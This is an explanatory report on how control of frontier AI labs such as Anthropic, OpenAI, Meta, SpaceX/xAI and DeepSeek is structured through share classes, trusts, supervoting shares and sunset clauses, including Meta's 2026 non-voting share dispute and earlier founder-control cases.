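# Governance designs that prevent any single person from controlling a frontier AI lab

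## How control of an AI company works and who holds it now

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. The few such labs include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek, and xAI, which the rocket maker SpaceX took over in February 2026. Each is a company or part of one, so control of its AI systems depends first on who holds the votes under company law, whom those votes put in charge, and what the people in charge may do without anyone else's approval. At several labs, one founder ultimately holds that control. Governance designs that prevent this change part of the usual arrangement, for instance by giving a trust the right to choose directors, by letting a founder's extra votes lapse after some years, or by giving an outsider a veto. Newspaper families, industrial foundations and governments selling off state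 companies used most of these devices for other purposes long before AI labs did.

### From the charter to the models

Control of an AI company starts with its charter, the document its founders file with a state to create the company. It is usually called a certificate of incorporation, but in Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, it is called a certificate of formation. The charter sets which classes of shares the company may issue, how many votes each class carries, which directors each class elects, and how those rules can be changed. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the directors normally propose a change and the stockholders then vote on it, so a person who can block either step can keep the charter as it is.

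An ordinary share carries both a claim on the company's value and a vote in its decisions, but a charter can separate the two. Anthropic has separated them more than most companies have. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its first sale of shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. The public buys Class A, with one vote a share. Strategic partners hold Class N, which has the same economic rights and almost no votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these partners include Amazon and Google. The other three classes carry votes but no economic rights. Class T belongs to a trust, Class F to the founders' joint company and Class E to employees. Other companies get a similar effect from a dual-class structure, in which supervoting shares often have ten votes each and ordinary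 shares have one. In both arrangements, a holder's share of the votes differs from their share of the economic ownership.

Stockholders vote mostly to elect the board of directors, which decides by majority. Control of the board therefore depends on who can fill more than half of its seats, and a charter can give that right to someone who has invested no money. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that at Anthropic the right belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. A controlling stockholder is a person or group whose votes, or actual influence, decide what the company does. The Nasdaq stock exchange has a related category, the "controlled company", which it exempts from some listing rules. Anthropic and SpaceX are both controlled companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk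 can run SpaceX without a majority of independent directors or the usual committees for nominating directors and setting pay.

Two of the labs also differ from ordinary companies in the duties their directors owe. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it materially affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The PBC form gives directors a lawful reason to turn down profit. But it doesn't give anyone a vote or a board seat, so a founder who controls an ordinary company would keep the same control if it became a PBC. And because the duty doesn't specify how much weight each interest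 should get, directors who side with the founder can usually present their decision as a balance of those interests.

A board's most important decisions are whom to appoint as chief executive and when to dismiss them. Boards typically keep the formal power of dismissal even where a founder has enough votes to replace the directors for using it, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. At SpaceX, by contrast, only the holders of Class B supervoting shares can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman, Wang and Binnie of Reuters reported in April 2026. Musk controls those votes, so he cannot be removed without his consent.

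Below the chief executive, control depends on management rather than company law. Staff take instructions from executives, and some staff hold the credentials for the data centres and for the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Control at this level includes deciding what to train, what the model should refuse to do, who may use it before release, and whether to release it. Fewer rules govern these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses the risks of a new model, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether to release it, though a safety committee of the nonprofit parent has the authority to halt a release. It is less clear who has the final say at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit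 mandate for executives to defer to the board on such a decision.

### Votes on paper and power in practice

Formal control of a company consists of votes and appointment rights. Actual control is the ability to get one's way, and someone else may have it. The best-known example is OpenAI in November 2023. The board used its right to dismiss Altman on 17 November. Its formal rights did not change that week, but employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

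Staff loyalty mattered so much because a lab is worth little without its researchers. Employees can also limit a chief executive by refusing orders, even a founder whom stockholders cannot remove. Directors learn most of what they know about a company from the executives they supervise, and the OpenAI board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Outsiders know even less. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law and nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well these companies are governed because they have to publish so little.

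Investors also have some influence over a lab, whatever its charter provides, because the lab needs enormous sums for computing and they can decline to fund the next round. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has raised outside money while keeping the votes. The internet company Tencent has invested about 20 billion yuan over two rounds and has no vote, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The one exception is China's national AI fund, which contributed only about 980 million yuan, roughly 2% of the first round, and stayed outside the arrangement that denies investors a vote. Tencent may still have informal influence over Liang, but that is hard to tell from registration records, which only show ownership.

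### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Formal and actual control can differ, so a company's charter alone doesn't show who controls it. Four questions help compare arrangements: who can remove the chief executive, who can change the rules, who can enforce them, and who learns in time that someone is breaking them.

A chief executive whom nobody can dismiss can wait out most other limits, so control depends first on who can remove the chief executive and who chose the people with that power. At Anthropic, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the LTBT's trustees choose most of the board. The founders took part in selecting the first trustees, which Frazier called "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, and most of the Foundation's other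 directors also sit on the Group's board.

A limit is also weak if the person it limits can repeal it. Anthropic has made its structure hard to alter by requiring substantial agreement among several parties. But a founder can just as well use hard-to-change rules to entrench personal power. At SpaceX, holders of Class B shares elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large shareholders, objected to this provision in a letter to the company, describing it as a second source of control, independent of the ten-to-one votes (CII 2026).

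A commitment can be enforced only if some person or office has standing to go to court or can impose a penalty. Part of OpenAI's structure rests on a memorandum of understanding with the attorney general of California, a public official outside the company. The memorandum confirms the Foundation's right to appoint and remove the Group's directors. When a lab only posts a policy on its website, it has no agreement with an outside party and can usually rewrite the policy.

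For an AI lab, the hardest governance question may be who learns of a decision in time to stop it. A court can unwind a share issue months later, but it cannot recall a model whose weights someone has copied, or undo what executives did with a system that they used internally and never announced. OpenAI partly addresses this by having Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, attend meetings of the Group's board as observers without votes. They should hear what the directors hear, though the directors themselves may not hear enough.

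### Who holds the decisive votes

The table gives formal control as of December 2026.

| Lab | Holder of the decisive votes | Can one person decide? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The LTBT for four of seven directors; seven co-founders jointly, with 50.1%, for most other votes | No |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of OpenAI Group | No |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | No, it takes both |
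| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Yes |

Three of the six labs answer to one person. The other three divide the decisive votes in quite different ways. At OpenAI, a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has more control than its equity alone would give it. When the company reorganised in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the equity, the Foundation held 26%, and staff and other investors held the rest, yet the Foundation alone appoints the directors. Its right to remove them is less exclusive, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain points out. At Alphabet, Google's parent, Page and Brin together hold roughly half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The pair are very hard to outvote, but neither has a majority alone, whereas Zuckerberg has one at Meta through the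 same kind of share.

Musk's position is stronger still, with about 82.4% of the votes, based on the figures in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That share could soon change. SpaceX and Tesla, the car maker that Musk also runs, could agree an all-stock merger by the end of the year, according to *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Holders of half of all Tesla's shares would need to approve the deal. *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026) puts his share of the votes after a merger at 56%, which would still be enough for control.

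DeepSeek has no American-style supervoting shares, but Liang's direct and indirect stake comes to about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The 31 outside investors in the second round, who reportedly put in about 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion), bought into a limited partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. In a limited partnership, one partner manages and the others supply capital. The managing partner here is a company 99% owned by Liang, and it controls how the partnership acts even though it holds only 0.0001% of the partnership. The first-round investors, apart from the national AI fund, invested through a similar vehicle under the same manager.

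### Why one person's control is a special worry in AI

When one person controls an ordinary company and runs it badly, the main losers are usually investors, who chose to buy the shares. Bad decisions at an advanced AI company can also harm people who never invested in it. Anthropic, as Lichtenberg noted, warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and if a single controller misjudged whether a model was safe to release, nobody above them could catch the mistake. Whoever controls a lab also decides who can use its models and for what, and those models may soon do a large part of the world's intellectual work. AI also weakens a check on people in charge. Someone who controls a bank or a car maker and wants to do something reckless or illegal needs many others to carry it out, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how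 much power staff can have, although they used it to bring back a chief executive. As AI systems do more of a lab's own work, the controller needs fewer willing people, and systems that obey one person could help that person gain power well beyond the company.

### The case for a strong founder

There are also serious arguments for founder control. A founder with secure votes can decide quickly, without having to win over other stockholders, and can spend for years on something that shows no profit. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, cites Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders, who used this kind of voting power to fund decade-long bets that succeeded, but adds that in many other cases it entrenched failure. At an AI lab, investors who want faster growth may press for an early model release or cuts to safety research, and a founder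 they cannot outvote can refuse. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says the votes of Anthropic's founders could similarly shield long-term research from demands for quick returns.

Investors seem willing to accept founder control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data that the finance professor Jay Ritter compiled. Ritter also tracked technology companies' returns for three years after listing, going back to 1980. Those with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed similar stocks by 2.4 points. This is decent evidence that founder control need not hurt stockholders, at least early on. It is weaker evidence that founder control causes the higher returns, because founders of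 the most sought-after companies are the ones who can insist on extra votes. The returns have almost no bearing on safety, since they don't include harm to people outside the company.

Some investors even regard Musk's freedom from constraint as a benefit in itself. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) argues that even his most fervent admirers should worry about loosening the limits on him. Their admiration is based on Musk as he is now, but he would keep his votes if he changed his mind, became less capable, or turned to a field he was never good at.

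The argument from investor pressure is the best of these for an AI lab, but the votes that let a founder refuse investors who want a model released early also let the founder refuse directors who want it held back. The argument also supports protection from public stockholders, not control by one person. Anthropic's public stockholders can never outvote its founders, but there are seven founders, who must agree among themselves, and a trust picks most of the board. Page and Brin share much the same protection. A lab can therefore plan for the long term without giving any one person the last word, although it may move more slowly when the people who share the votes disagree.

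## Supervoting shares: how a minority owner keeps control

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but has about 60.6% of the votes (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). Economists call the gap between a holder's votes and economic ownership the wedge. Meta's charter creates this wedge by giving ten votes to each Class B share and one to each Class A share, the kind the public buys. Zuckerberg holds nearly all of the Class B shares.

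### The arithmetic

Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company, all in special shares with k votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder has ks votes for every 1 − s votes the others have, so the founder's portion of the total is ks / (ks + 1 − s). That is more than half when ks > 1 − s, or equivalently when s > 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share, a founder needs just over 1/11 of the equity, or 9.1%. With twenty, a founder needs just over 1/21, or 4.8%. *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* (Gould and Ludlow, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that these are the usual multiples at American technology companies. At ten votes a share, the formula gives Zuckerberg 60.7% of the votes for his 13.4% of the equity, almost exactly the reported figure.

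Selling shares and dilution normally push a founder down towards the threshold. Supervoting shares usually turn into ordinary shares when the holder sells them, as Meta's do, but Zuckerberg could still sell nearly a third of his stake before he fell to 9.1%. Dilution happens when a company issues ordinary shares to pay employees or raise money, which adds votes that the founder doesn't hold. Meta offset this for years by using its own cash to buy back Class A shares, which helped to raise Zuckerberg's portion of the votes from 53.7% in 2013 to today's figure.

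Non-voting stock gets around both. Suppose the company gives every stockholder n non-voting shares for each share they hold. Nobody's votes change, but the founder can now sell or give away the new shares without losing any votes. If the founder sells all of them, the equity needed for a majority falls to 1/((n + 1)(k + 1)). The table gives the result for a few values.

| Votes per founder share | No non-voting stock | One non-voting share for each existing share | Twenty for each existing share |
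| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.5% | 0.43% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0.23% |

According to the stockholders who are suing him, Zuckerberg first asked Meta's directors in 2026 for the twenty-for-one ratio shown in the last column.

As a controller's stake shrinks, they bear less of the loss from a bad decision. Suppose a decision gives the controller a private benefit B and costs the company L. A controller who owns a fraction α of the company bears only αL of that loss, and so comes out ahead if L is less than B/α. With 13.4% of the equity, a controller who gained $1 billion privately would come out ahead as long as the company lost less than about $7.5 billion. With 5%, the limit would be $20 billion. Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel built their case against small-minority controllers on this effect in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*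 (2019). They read the charters of American dual-class companies and found that a substantial majority would let the controller go below 10% of the equity without losing control.

Their argument applies only in part to AI. The formula still works if the private benefit is something other than money, as it could easily be, such as influence over a widely used model's answers about politics. But L counts only the company's losses, so it leaves out harm to people outside the company unless that harm leads to a fine or a lost customer. A founder who owned every share of a lab would have no wedge and would protect the lab's value, but would still have as much power over its models as Zuckerberg has over Meta's.

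### What the studies of dual-class companies found

The best-known American study is *Extreme Governance* (2010), by the economists Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick. They listed every dual-class company they could find in the United States from 1995 to 2002, about 6% of public companies. Insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights on average. Because the two differ in these companies, the economists could estimate separately how each affects a company's value. They found that Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, was higher where insiders owned more of the economic rights and lower where they held more of the votes.

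Founders don't choose share structures at random, so a correlation between the wedge and company value could mislead. Gompers and colleagues therefore tried to predict dual-class status from facts that predated the listing, such as whether the company was named after a person, and used only the predicted part to estimate the effect on value. The estimates kept their sign and size but became less statistically certain. This is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that the wedge lowers value.

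In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie compared dual-class companies with wider and narrower wedges to see where the value might go. Where the wedge was wider, stock prices implied that outside investors valued each extra dollar of the company's cash less, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it. Chief executives also earned more, managers more often announced acquisitions that lowered the share price, and capital spending added less value. All four results fit the B/α story, and it would be odd to see all of them if separating votes from ownership were harmless.

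In Jay Ritter's data on new listings, by contrast, dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks. The structure has also become much more popular. Lichtenberg reported that 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter's findings contradict the other studies less than they appear to, because he measured technology companies just after listing, while the others covered all industries and many older companies, and the benefit of founder control seems to fade with age. Ritter also compared dual-class companies with single-class ones, whereas Masulis and colleagues compared dual-class companies with one another. It is quite possible that the best founders get extra votes, and that they do slightly worse with an extreme wedge than they would with a moderate one.

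This research uses Tobin's Q and stock returns to measure effects on investors, not misuse of power. Even the "private benefits" in these studies are mostly high pay and vanity acquisitions. An AI lab's share price might well go up if its controller used the lab's systems to win favours from a government or to get an illegitimate hold over one.

### SpaceX after it absorbed xAI

SpaceX took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). Control of xAI's Grok models therefore now depends on shareholder votes at SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company that listed in June 2026. Before the listing, The Next Web put Musk's holding at about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. The later, amended filing implies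 that he holds about 82.4% of the votes.

If Musk's 42% of the equity were all in ten-vote shares and nobody else held any, he would have 88% of the votes. The reported figures are lower, which suggests that other insiders also hold some supervoting stock or that some of Musk's shares have only one vote. Either way, his stake is far above the 9.1% threshold.

The threshold hardly matters at SpaceX, because only Class B holders can vote to remove Musk or to elect 51% of the directors. Issuing ordinary shares would not weaken those rights. If Musk sold most of his stock but kept a majority of the Class B shares, however few remained, he would still choose most of the board and decide whether he kept his job. Zuckerberg has no such rights at Meta, where a large enough issue of voting stock would end his majority and let the new majority replace the directors.

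An outside investor who wanted Musk gone would have to persuade him to leave or persuade a court that he had broken the law. SpaceX's charter and its Texas incorporation make the legal route harder too.

Musk has sought less control at Tesla, which has a single class of stock. In 2024 he wanted at least 25% of the votes there, and Gould and Ludlow recount him saying that this would not let him control the company "even if I go bonkers". SpaceX has no such protection. Musk also threatened to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla if he didn't get the votes. A founder whose talent or reputation investors are paying for can make such a threat without holding a majority of the shares or votes. Tesla's directors later gave him a pay package that could take his stake to 25% or more.

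### Meta's outside stockholders

Meta's public stockholders have voted against Zuckerberg's wishes for years, but this is hard to see because Meta publishes only the combined totals for both share classes. Meta (2026) counted about 342 million Class B shares and 1,758 million Class A shares present at its May 2026 annual meeting. With ten votes each, the Class B shares had 66% of the votes at the meeting. Assuming that all the Class B votes went against a proposal, it would have failed with 34% in favour even if every Class A holder had backed it, and a proposal that got 25% would have won nearly three quarters of the Class A votes. A stockholder proposal on the website of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a network of investors, asked Meta to report each class separately. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta* argues that this would show whether the two groups of owners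 want the same things.

In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) proposed giving stockholders two non-voting shares for each share they held. Zuckerberg had pledged to give away 99% of his stock, and the plan would have let him give away two thirds of it without losing any votes. His own votes carried the plan, although more than 70% of the disinterested shares opposed it (Libbey 2026, *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*). Google's founders had pushed through a similar plan in 2012 against more than 85% of the Class A votes cast.

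Stockholders sued Facebook over its plan to issue new shares. Their filings quoted text messages from Marc Andreessen, a member of the committee that was supposed to bargain with Zuckerberg on behalf of the other stockholders. During the talks, Andreessen told Zuckerberg how the committee was receiving his arguments. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, five days before the trial and before Zuckerberg had to testify. Zuckerberg explained that the stock had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and keep control for twenty years or more without the new shares. The lawsuit stopped the gap between his voting power and his ownership from widening, but it didn't take away any of the votes he already had.

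### The non-voting shares of 2026

Nine years later Zuckerberg tried again, and this time the company needed money. Meta's spending on AI had grown so fast that its free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. It had stopped buying back shares. In October Meta announced that it was offering investors $22.5 billion of Class A stock along with preferred shares. Californians were about to vote on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of billionaires.

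A committee of three directors, Robert Kimmitt, Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu, negotiated with Zuckerberg for months. Most public information about the talks comes from Meta's filings and from a lawsuit that draws on them, so some of it is one side's account. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) gives the plaintiffs' version. In August Zuckerberg asked for twenty new non-voting Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. The committee called this "excessive" and offered a smaller dividend, payable only if the tax passed and just large enough to cover the bill. Zuckerberg then allegedly threatened to leave California and to block any new voting shares that Meta wanted to issue to fund its plans. Gerut found in Meta's filing that the committee members at one point discussed resigning.

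The final terms gave each side something. Every stockholder was to get one Class C share per existing share. Zuckerberg could sell 20% of his at once, worth about $23.8 billion. The other 80% would be "stapled", meaning that he could sell them only if he also sold or converted an equal number of voting shares. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) calls the contract with these limits the Founder Alignment Agreement. He would get more Class C stock later only if Meta's share price hit very high targets. He promised to stay in California for eight years, according to CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg threatened to leave California over proposed billionaire tax, Meta says*. The directors had also asked for terms that would eventually end his special votes, but Libbey writes that Zuckerberg refused.

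The board approved the plan on 19 October. The next day, seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies, which together held 56.1% of the votes, signed a written consent. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), its notice to other stockholders, says this was the only stockholder approval the law required. There was no meeting and nobody else got to vote, so this time there is no record of what the other owners thought.

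Zuckerberg would gain less at first than the headlines implied. After the dividend, half of his economic stake would be in Class C shares. Selling a fifth of those would reduce his whole stake by a tenth, from 13.4% of the equity to about 12.1%. The tax did not endanger his control either. Knauth (2026), in *Facebook-Konzern*, cites a Bloomberg estimate of $219 billion for his fortune, so the bill would have been around $11 billion. If he had sold Class B shares to pay it, his share of the votes would have fallen from 60.6% to roughly 59%, ignoring tax on the sale.

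The larger gain is in future fundraising, because with Class C stock Meta could raise any amount without shrinking Zuckerberg's majority. By the vote totals in its notice, Meta could issue about 1.2 billion more Class A shares before he lost that majority, and Gerut reports that it could have raised about $700 billion this way. That is about thirty times the October offering, but a company that spends $135 billion to $140 billion a year on data centres and other investment could conceivably reach that limit.

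Meta's defence is that an independent committee unanimously recommended the plan, and that the plan lets the company raise capital and pay staff without diluting existing holders' votes. The committee clearly did bargain, and one share for each existing share is far less than twenty. But it was bargaining with Zuckerberg, who could replace it, and Xu disclosed that he is a personal friend of Zuckerberg's. Directors in that position can get better financial terms, and these did, but they got no concession on the one point that affected control.

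The first suit was filed on 27 October, and the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about Delaware companies, has since combined ten of them. Meta wanted a full trial before the plan took effect on 19 January 2027. The court refused and set a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan until the trial (Law360, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). The same court had just blocked a restructuring meant to preserve the control of the founders of Cloudflare, an internet services company (Law360, *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*). In November Meta agreed not to issue the shares while the case continues. The trial is due in April 2027 (Scott, 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*). The charter change still takes effect in January (Dobler, 2026, *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während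 der Klagen aus*), so Meta could issue the stock soon after a win.

California's voters, meanwhile, rejected the tax in early November. Meta kept the plan.

### Extra votes in the boardroom

A founder can also get extra votes as a director rather than as a stockholder, because Delaware law lets a charter give some directors more votes than others. In 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had such votes at Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company she founded. Her board vote reportedly counted for one more than those of all the other directors combined. The site also reported that the founding team's shares had 100 votes each and that the team had let Murati cast those votes. The report relied on unnamed people, not a published charter, so the details may be wrong or out of date.

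If the report is right, Murati has tighter control of her company than Zuckerberg has of Meta. Meta's directors can outvote Zuckerberg or dismiss him as chief executive, and he would then have to use his stockholder votes to replace them, in public and with some delay. Murati would have n + 1 votes on a board with n other directors, who have one vote each. She could never lose a board vote, including one on her own dismissal, so the other directors could, in effect, only advise her. Investors still put about $2 billion into the company in 2025.

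Murati's votes made it impossible to dismiss her, but she still lost people whose work the company depended on. In January 2026 she parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the company's technology chief, who returned to OpenAI along with another co-founder, Luke Metz.

### When founders with special votes still lost

Travis Kalanick of Uber and Adam Neumann of WeWork both had supervoting shares, and both lost their jobs. Kalanick had much less voting power than is sometimes assumed. According to a lawsuit that Benchmark, an early investor, filed in August 2017, he held about 10% of Uber's stock and 16% of the votes. His control depended on two allies with large holdings and on his right to fill three board seats. In June 2017, after months of scandal over sexual harassment and other misconduct at the company, five investors with roughly 40% of the votes sent him a letter demanding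 that he resign, and he did so within hours.

The investors couldn't outvote Kalanick. But Uber had lost about $2.8 billion the year before and would need new money and eventually a stock market listing, which would have been very difficult while its main backers openly opposed him. He kept his seat on the board and in September used his appointment right to add two directors without consulting the others. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, settled the matter by offering billions of dollars. As part of the deal, the board agreed in October to abolish the supervoting shares.

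WeWork, which rented out shared offices, is the better test because Neumann did have a majority of the votes. When the company filed to go public in August 2019, his shares carried twenty votes each and he could have dismissed the entire board. Investors disliked the company's losses and his dealings with it. WeWork cut his votes to ten a share, but its expected valuation kept falling, from $47 billion in January to perhaps a quarter of that. A $6 billion bank loan depended on the listing raising at least $3 billion, and without the listing and the loan, WeWork would run out of cash before the end of the year. SoftBank, its largest backer, turned against Neumann. On 24 September he stepped down as chief executive and agreed to cut his votes to three a share, which ended his majority. A month later SoftBank rescued the company and he gave up the rest of his control. In exchange he got, among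 other things, the right to sell SoftBank up to about $970 million of stock.

Neumann's votes did not keep him in control, but he wasn't exactly overthrown. He could have fired the directors and stayed in charge as the company failed. He gave up control because it was about to become worthless and somebody was willing to pay him for it.

Investors have less influence over a company that can fund itself, as Meta shows. In 2022 its stock lost almost two thirds of its value while its virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion. The falling price had some effect on Zuckerberg, who laid off 11,000 people and cut costs, but he kept his job and the division. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta* attributes a $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in October 2025 to alarm about AI spending. Meta went on to spend more. People who sell their shares in a profitable company reduce the founder's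 wealth and the value of employees' stock, but the company doesn't need their money to keep operating.

Few frontier labs can pay for their computing out of revenue, so most depend on investors, as Uber and WeWork did. That dependence doesn't always weaken a founder's control. Neumann lost control of WeWork because he had no other source of funds, but a lab that many investors are eager to buy into can take money from those who ask for the fewest rights, as DeepSeek did when it sold stakes without votes. Meta's need for capital in 2026 may even have helped its founder. If the plaintiffs are right, he got terms that suited him by threatening to block new voting shares.

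A founder can also merge a lab into a company with more money. On its own, xAI would have had to keep going back to investors. SpaceX's launch and satellite businesses made about $8 billion in profit in 2025, according to The Next Web, and the company aimed to raise up to $75 billion more by listing its shares. Since the merger, anyone who wants to pressure Musk over xAI by withholding money has to withhold it from SpaceX as a whole.

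Even where investors have this power, they have used it to protect their investment. Uber's investors tolerated years of reported lawbreaking while the company's value rose, and acted when scandal threatened that value. WeWork's investors acted when its planned stock market listing failed. If a lab's controller misused its models in a way that made the lab more valuable, investors would have little financial reason to intervene, and the lab's earnings would make it less dependent on them.

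## Sunset clauses: ending special votes by date or event

A sunset clause is a charter rule that turns supervoting shares into ordinary shares on a set date or after a set event, so nobody has to outvote the founder. Meta's directors asked Zuckerberg for one in 2026 and he refused, but many founders accept some version when they first sell shares to the public. Winden (2018), in *Sunrise, Sunset*, read the charters of 139 American dual-class companies and found that 74 had no effective sunset. This was true of 80% of the companies that listed before 2000 and 40% of those that listed later.

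### Four triggers and how founders get around them

The simplest clause ends special votes on a set date, usually an anniversary of the company's stock market listing. Twenty-five of Winden's companies had a clause of this kind, with periods ranging from five to 28 years. A founder can weaken a date clause at the outset by negotiating a late date or adding a condition. At RingCentral, a cloud telephone company, special votes were to end after seven years, except for holders who had kept at least half of the supervoting shares they had at the listing. Under such a condition, a founder who sells slowly enough can keep the votes for life. Fisch and Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, describe a similar condition at Pinterest.

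An ownership trigger takes effect when the supervoting shares become too small a part of the company. The most common version is based on their percentage of all shares outstanding, so the trigger gets closer both when the founder sells and when the company issues new shares to other people. Forty-eight companies used this version, and just over half of those set the level at 10%. Nineteen used a version that depends only on how many supervoting shares are left, or how many the founder has sold. Some levels are so low that they hardly matter. At Forest City, a property company, the number of supervoting shares had to fall by more than 99%, while at Ford it has to fall by a little over half.

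A founder can delay an ownership trigger by borrowing against shares instead of selling them. A founder who controls the company can also have it buy back ordinary shares, pay staff in cash rather than shares, or raise money with non-voting stock if the clause doesn't count that stock.

Clauses that end special votes when the founder dies were rare in the twentieth century, but 57% of the companies in Winden's sample that listed from 2010 onwards had one. Typically a founder's shares convert nine months after death. Some of these clauses have large gaps. At the games company Zynga, the clause for founder Mark Pincus left out any shares he had already moved into trusts or similar entities. Under the 2015 charter of Alphabet, Google's parent, Page's or Brin's supervoting shares convert when he dies, or nine months later if he had already transferred them to the other founder. So one founder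 could apparently hand his shares to the other while both are alive, giving one person roughly half of Alphabet's votes.

Only three companies in the survey tied special votes to the founder's job. At two of them, CarGurus and Hamilton Lane, the votes end only if the founders voluntarily give up every job and board seat, so a founder could hand over to a new chief executive, stay on as a director and keep control. The investment bank Moelis has a stricter clause, which also ends the votes if the founder is convicted of a felony or doesn't devote enough time to the company. But a clause that depends on dismissal is weak because founders can use their votes to choose the directors who would have to dismiss them.

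Facebook's 2016 plan for non-voting shares included both kinds of clause. They would have ended Zuckerberg's special votes if he resigned or the board dismissed him for cause, and otherwise three years after his death. The company dropped the clauses along with the new shares.

A transfer clause converts a supervoting share when its holder sells it or gives it away, so a buyer or heir gets only ordinary votes. Google's 2004 listing made these clauses popular. In Winden's sample, 30 of 50 companies before that listing let holders pass on their special votes freely, compared with 14 of 84 afterwards. Without a transfer clause, control can pass to the holder's family. Sumner Redstone controlled the media company CBS through a family company at the age of 95 and in declining health, and Fisch and Solomon write that his daughter had in effect taken over that control. Marc Moore, writing in the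 *William & Mary Business Law Review*, prefers transfer triggers to those based on dates or ownership levels.

Founders can avoid a transfer clause by not selling, and many clauses exempt trusts set up for estate planning. The clause can even concentrate control. Suppose a founder and an early investor each hold 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes a share, and the public holds the other 80, with one vote a share. The founder has 36% of the votes. When the investor sells, the investor's shares drop to one vote each, and the founder's portion of the votes rises to 53% without the founder buying any shares.

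### The Trade Desk's 10% trigger

In March 2020 The Trade Desk, which sells software for buying online advertising, was getting close to an ownership trigger. Its Class B shares, with ten votes each, would all become ordinary Class A shares once they made up less than 10% of the stock. They made up 11.2% at the time, and Jeff Green, the founder and chief executive, held 98% of them. *Extending Dual Class Stock* (Berger, Fisch and Solomon, 2023) describes the case in detail, though Berger's law firm represented Green.

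Of every 100 shares in the company, 11.2 are Class B. If Green sells y of these, which turns them into Class A, and the company issues x new Class A shares, Class B falls to (11.2 − y) / (100 + x) of the total. This is below the 10% trigger when x + 10y > 12, so each share Green sold counted as much toward the trigger as ten shares the company issued. If Green sold nothing, the company could issue 12 new shares for every existing 100 before the trigger took effect. If the company issued nothing, Green could sell only 1.2, or about 11% of the class.

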